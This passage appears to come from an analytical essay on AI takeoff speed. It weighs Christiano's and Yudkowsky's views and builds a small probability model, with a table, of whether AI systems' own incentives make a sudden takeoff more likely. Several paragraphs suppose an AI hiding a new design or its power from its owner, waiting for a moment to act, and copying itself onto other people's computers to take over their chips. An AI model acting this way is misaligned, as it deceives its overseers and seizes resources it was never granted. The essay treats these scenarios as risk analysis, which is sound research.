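Christiano also argued that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in an important field, people notice its promise and invest heavily well before it pulls ahead. This is probably his strongest reason to expect a smooth takeoff, but it depends on people being able to see the new approach early. He accepted that large private projects could seem to appear suddenly if they worked in secret for a while, though he thought this was becoming less common.

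An AI with a reason to take off alone could try to hide its approach. If it found a promising new design and told nobody, it would be the only one working on that design, however many people worked on AI. This may be the best way to connect steven0461's incentive with the history of technology, because progress is usually smooth partly because many people work on the same approach, and secrecy would prevent that. But the AI would also go without the investment that normally helps a new approach catch up.

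### What could be new with AI

Unlike a steam engine, an AI might hide its power from its owner or wait for a good moment to use it, so a jump could happen even if every person involved preferred gradual progress. But if a company would already take every chance to make a jump, an AI that also wants one creates no extra chances unless it can do something the company can't. The AI's own choice matters most when it and its owner want different things, which is also when it has to hide.

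An AI can also copy itself. AI Impacts argues that this is no reason to expect a jump, because companies can copy any software cheaply. A new audio player can run on millions of machines, but most of those machines already have one nearly as good. Copying can therefore magnify an existing jump but is unlikely to create one. If an AI that is 10 percent better replaces an older AI on every chip, total useful work rises by only 10 percent.

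This reply is weaker if most chips aren't running AI. Suppose only a tenth of the world's chips run AI, and a new AI that is just 10 percent better per copy than its predecessor spreads to every chip. The amount of work that AI does would rise elevenfold. An AI that copied itself onto other people's computers also wouldn't have to wait for customers. But the older AI could have spread the same way if it had been willing and able to, so the jump would come from the new system's willingness or ability to take over the chips. The room for such a jump shrinks as companies use more of their chips for AI.

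The last difference is that an AI may need fewer outside partners than Engelbart did. His team couldn't do the work of the thousands of engineers who improved its computers and software, but an advanced AI might be able to do much of that work itself. Yudkowsky noted that someone who writes better software still has to get chips from a company like Intel and electricity from a utility, and an AI would need both too. He also saw no equivalent in computing as a whole to the Manhattan Project, when one country's lead briefly gave it supreme military power. Independence is more plausible for an AI than it was for UberTool, but an AI that can't make its own chips would be only partly independent.

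### Adjusting the estimate

Let b be the chance of a sudden takeoff if no system tries to influence how it happens. Let c be the chance that, if the takeoff would otherwise be gradual, a system wants to make it sudden and succeeds. Let d be the chance that, if it would otherwise be sudden, a system restrains it. The overall chance of a sudden takeoff is then

b(1 − d) + (1 − b)c

With b at 10 percent and c at 3 percent, the result is 12.7 percent if d is zero and 11.7 percent if d is 10 percent. These numbers are only illustrative. A c of 3 percent could mean a 30 percent chance that a system wants a sudden takeoff and a 10 percent chance that it can bring one about. The 18 percent in the first section's example corresponds to a c of about 9 percent. Since b already includes jumps that inventors and companies wanted, c should include only those that happen because the AI chose them.

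The incentive lowers the estimate if restraint prevents more sudden takeoffs than ambition creates, which happens when bd is greater than (1 − b)c. The table shows how this depends on the base rate, with c fixed at 3 percent.

| Base rate (b) | Estimate if d = 0 | Estimate if d = 10% | The incentive lowers the estimate if d is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 3.9% | Impossible |
| 10% | 12.7% | 11.7% | 27% |
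| 30% | 32.1% | 29.1% | 7% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 46.5% | 3% |

steven0461's argument matters most to people who accept the historical case for gradual progress. If b is 1 percent, a c of 3 percent makes a sudden takeoff about four times as likely. Someone who already expects a sudden takeoff has less to learn from it and more reason to think about restraint, because there are more sudden takeoffs for a cautious system to prevent.

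Suppose a system is equally able to cause a jump and to prevent one. If b, the chance of a jump without the system's influence, is 10 percent, the incentive raises the estimated chance of a jump unless systems are more than nine times as likely to want a gradual takeoff as a sudden one. Even if most systems prefer a gradual takeoff, perhaps because they fear their successors, their preference usually changes nothing because the takeoff would probably have been gradual anyway.

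But preventing a jump may be much easier than causing one. A system might only have to do its research slowly or delay a risky successor. If it has a 50 percent chance of being able to prevent a jump and a 60 percent chance of wanting to, d is 30 percent. With b at 10 percent and c at 3 percent, the estimate falls to 9.7 percent, slightly below the base rate. This may overstate the effect of restraint, because a system can't prevent a jump that happens before it exists, or one that its developer achieves with a different system.

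With a base rate of 10 percent and no restraint, c would have to be about 44 percent for a sudden takeoff to be as likely as a gradual one.
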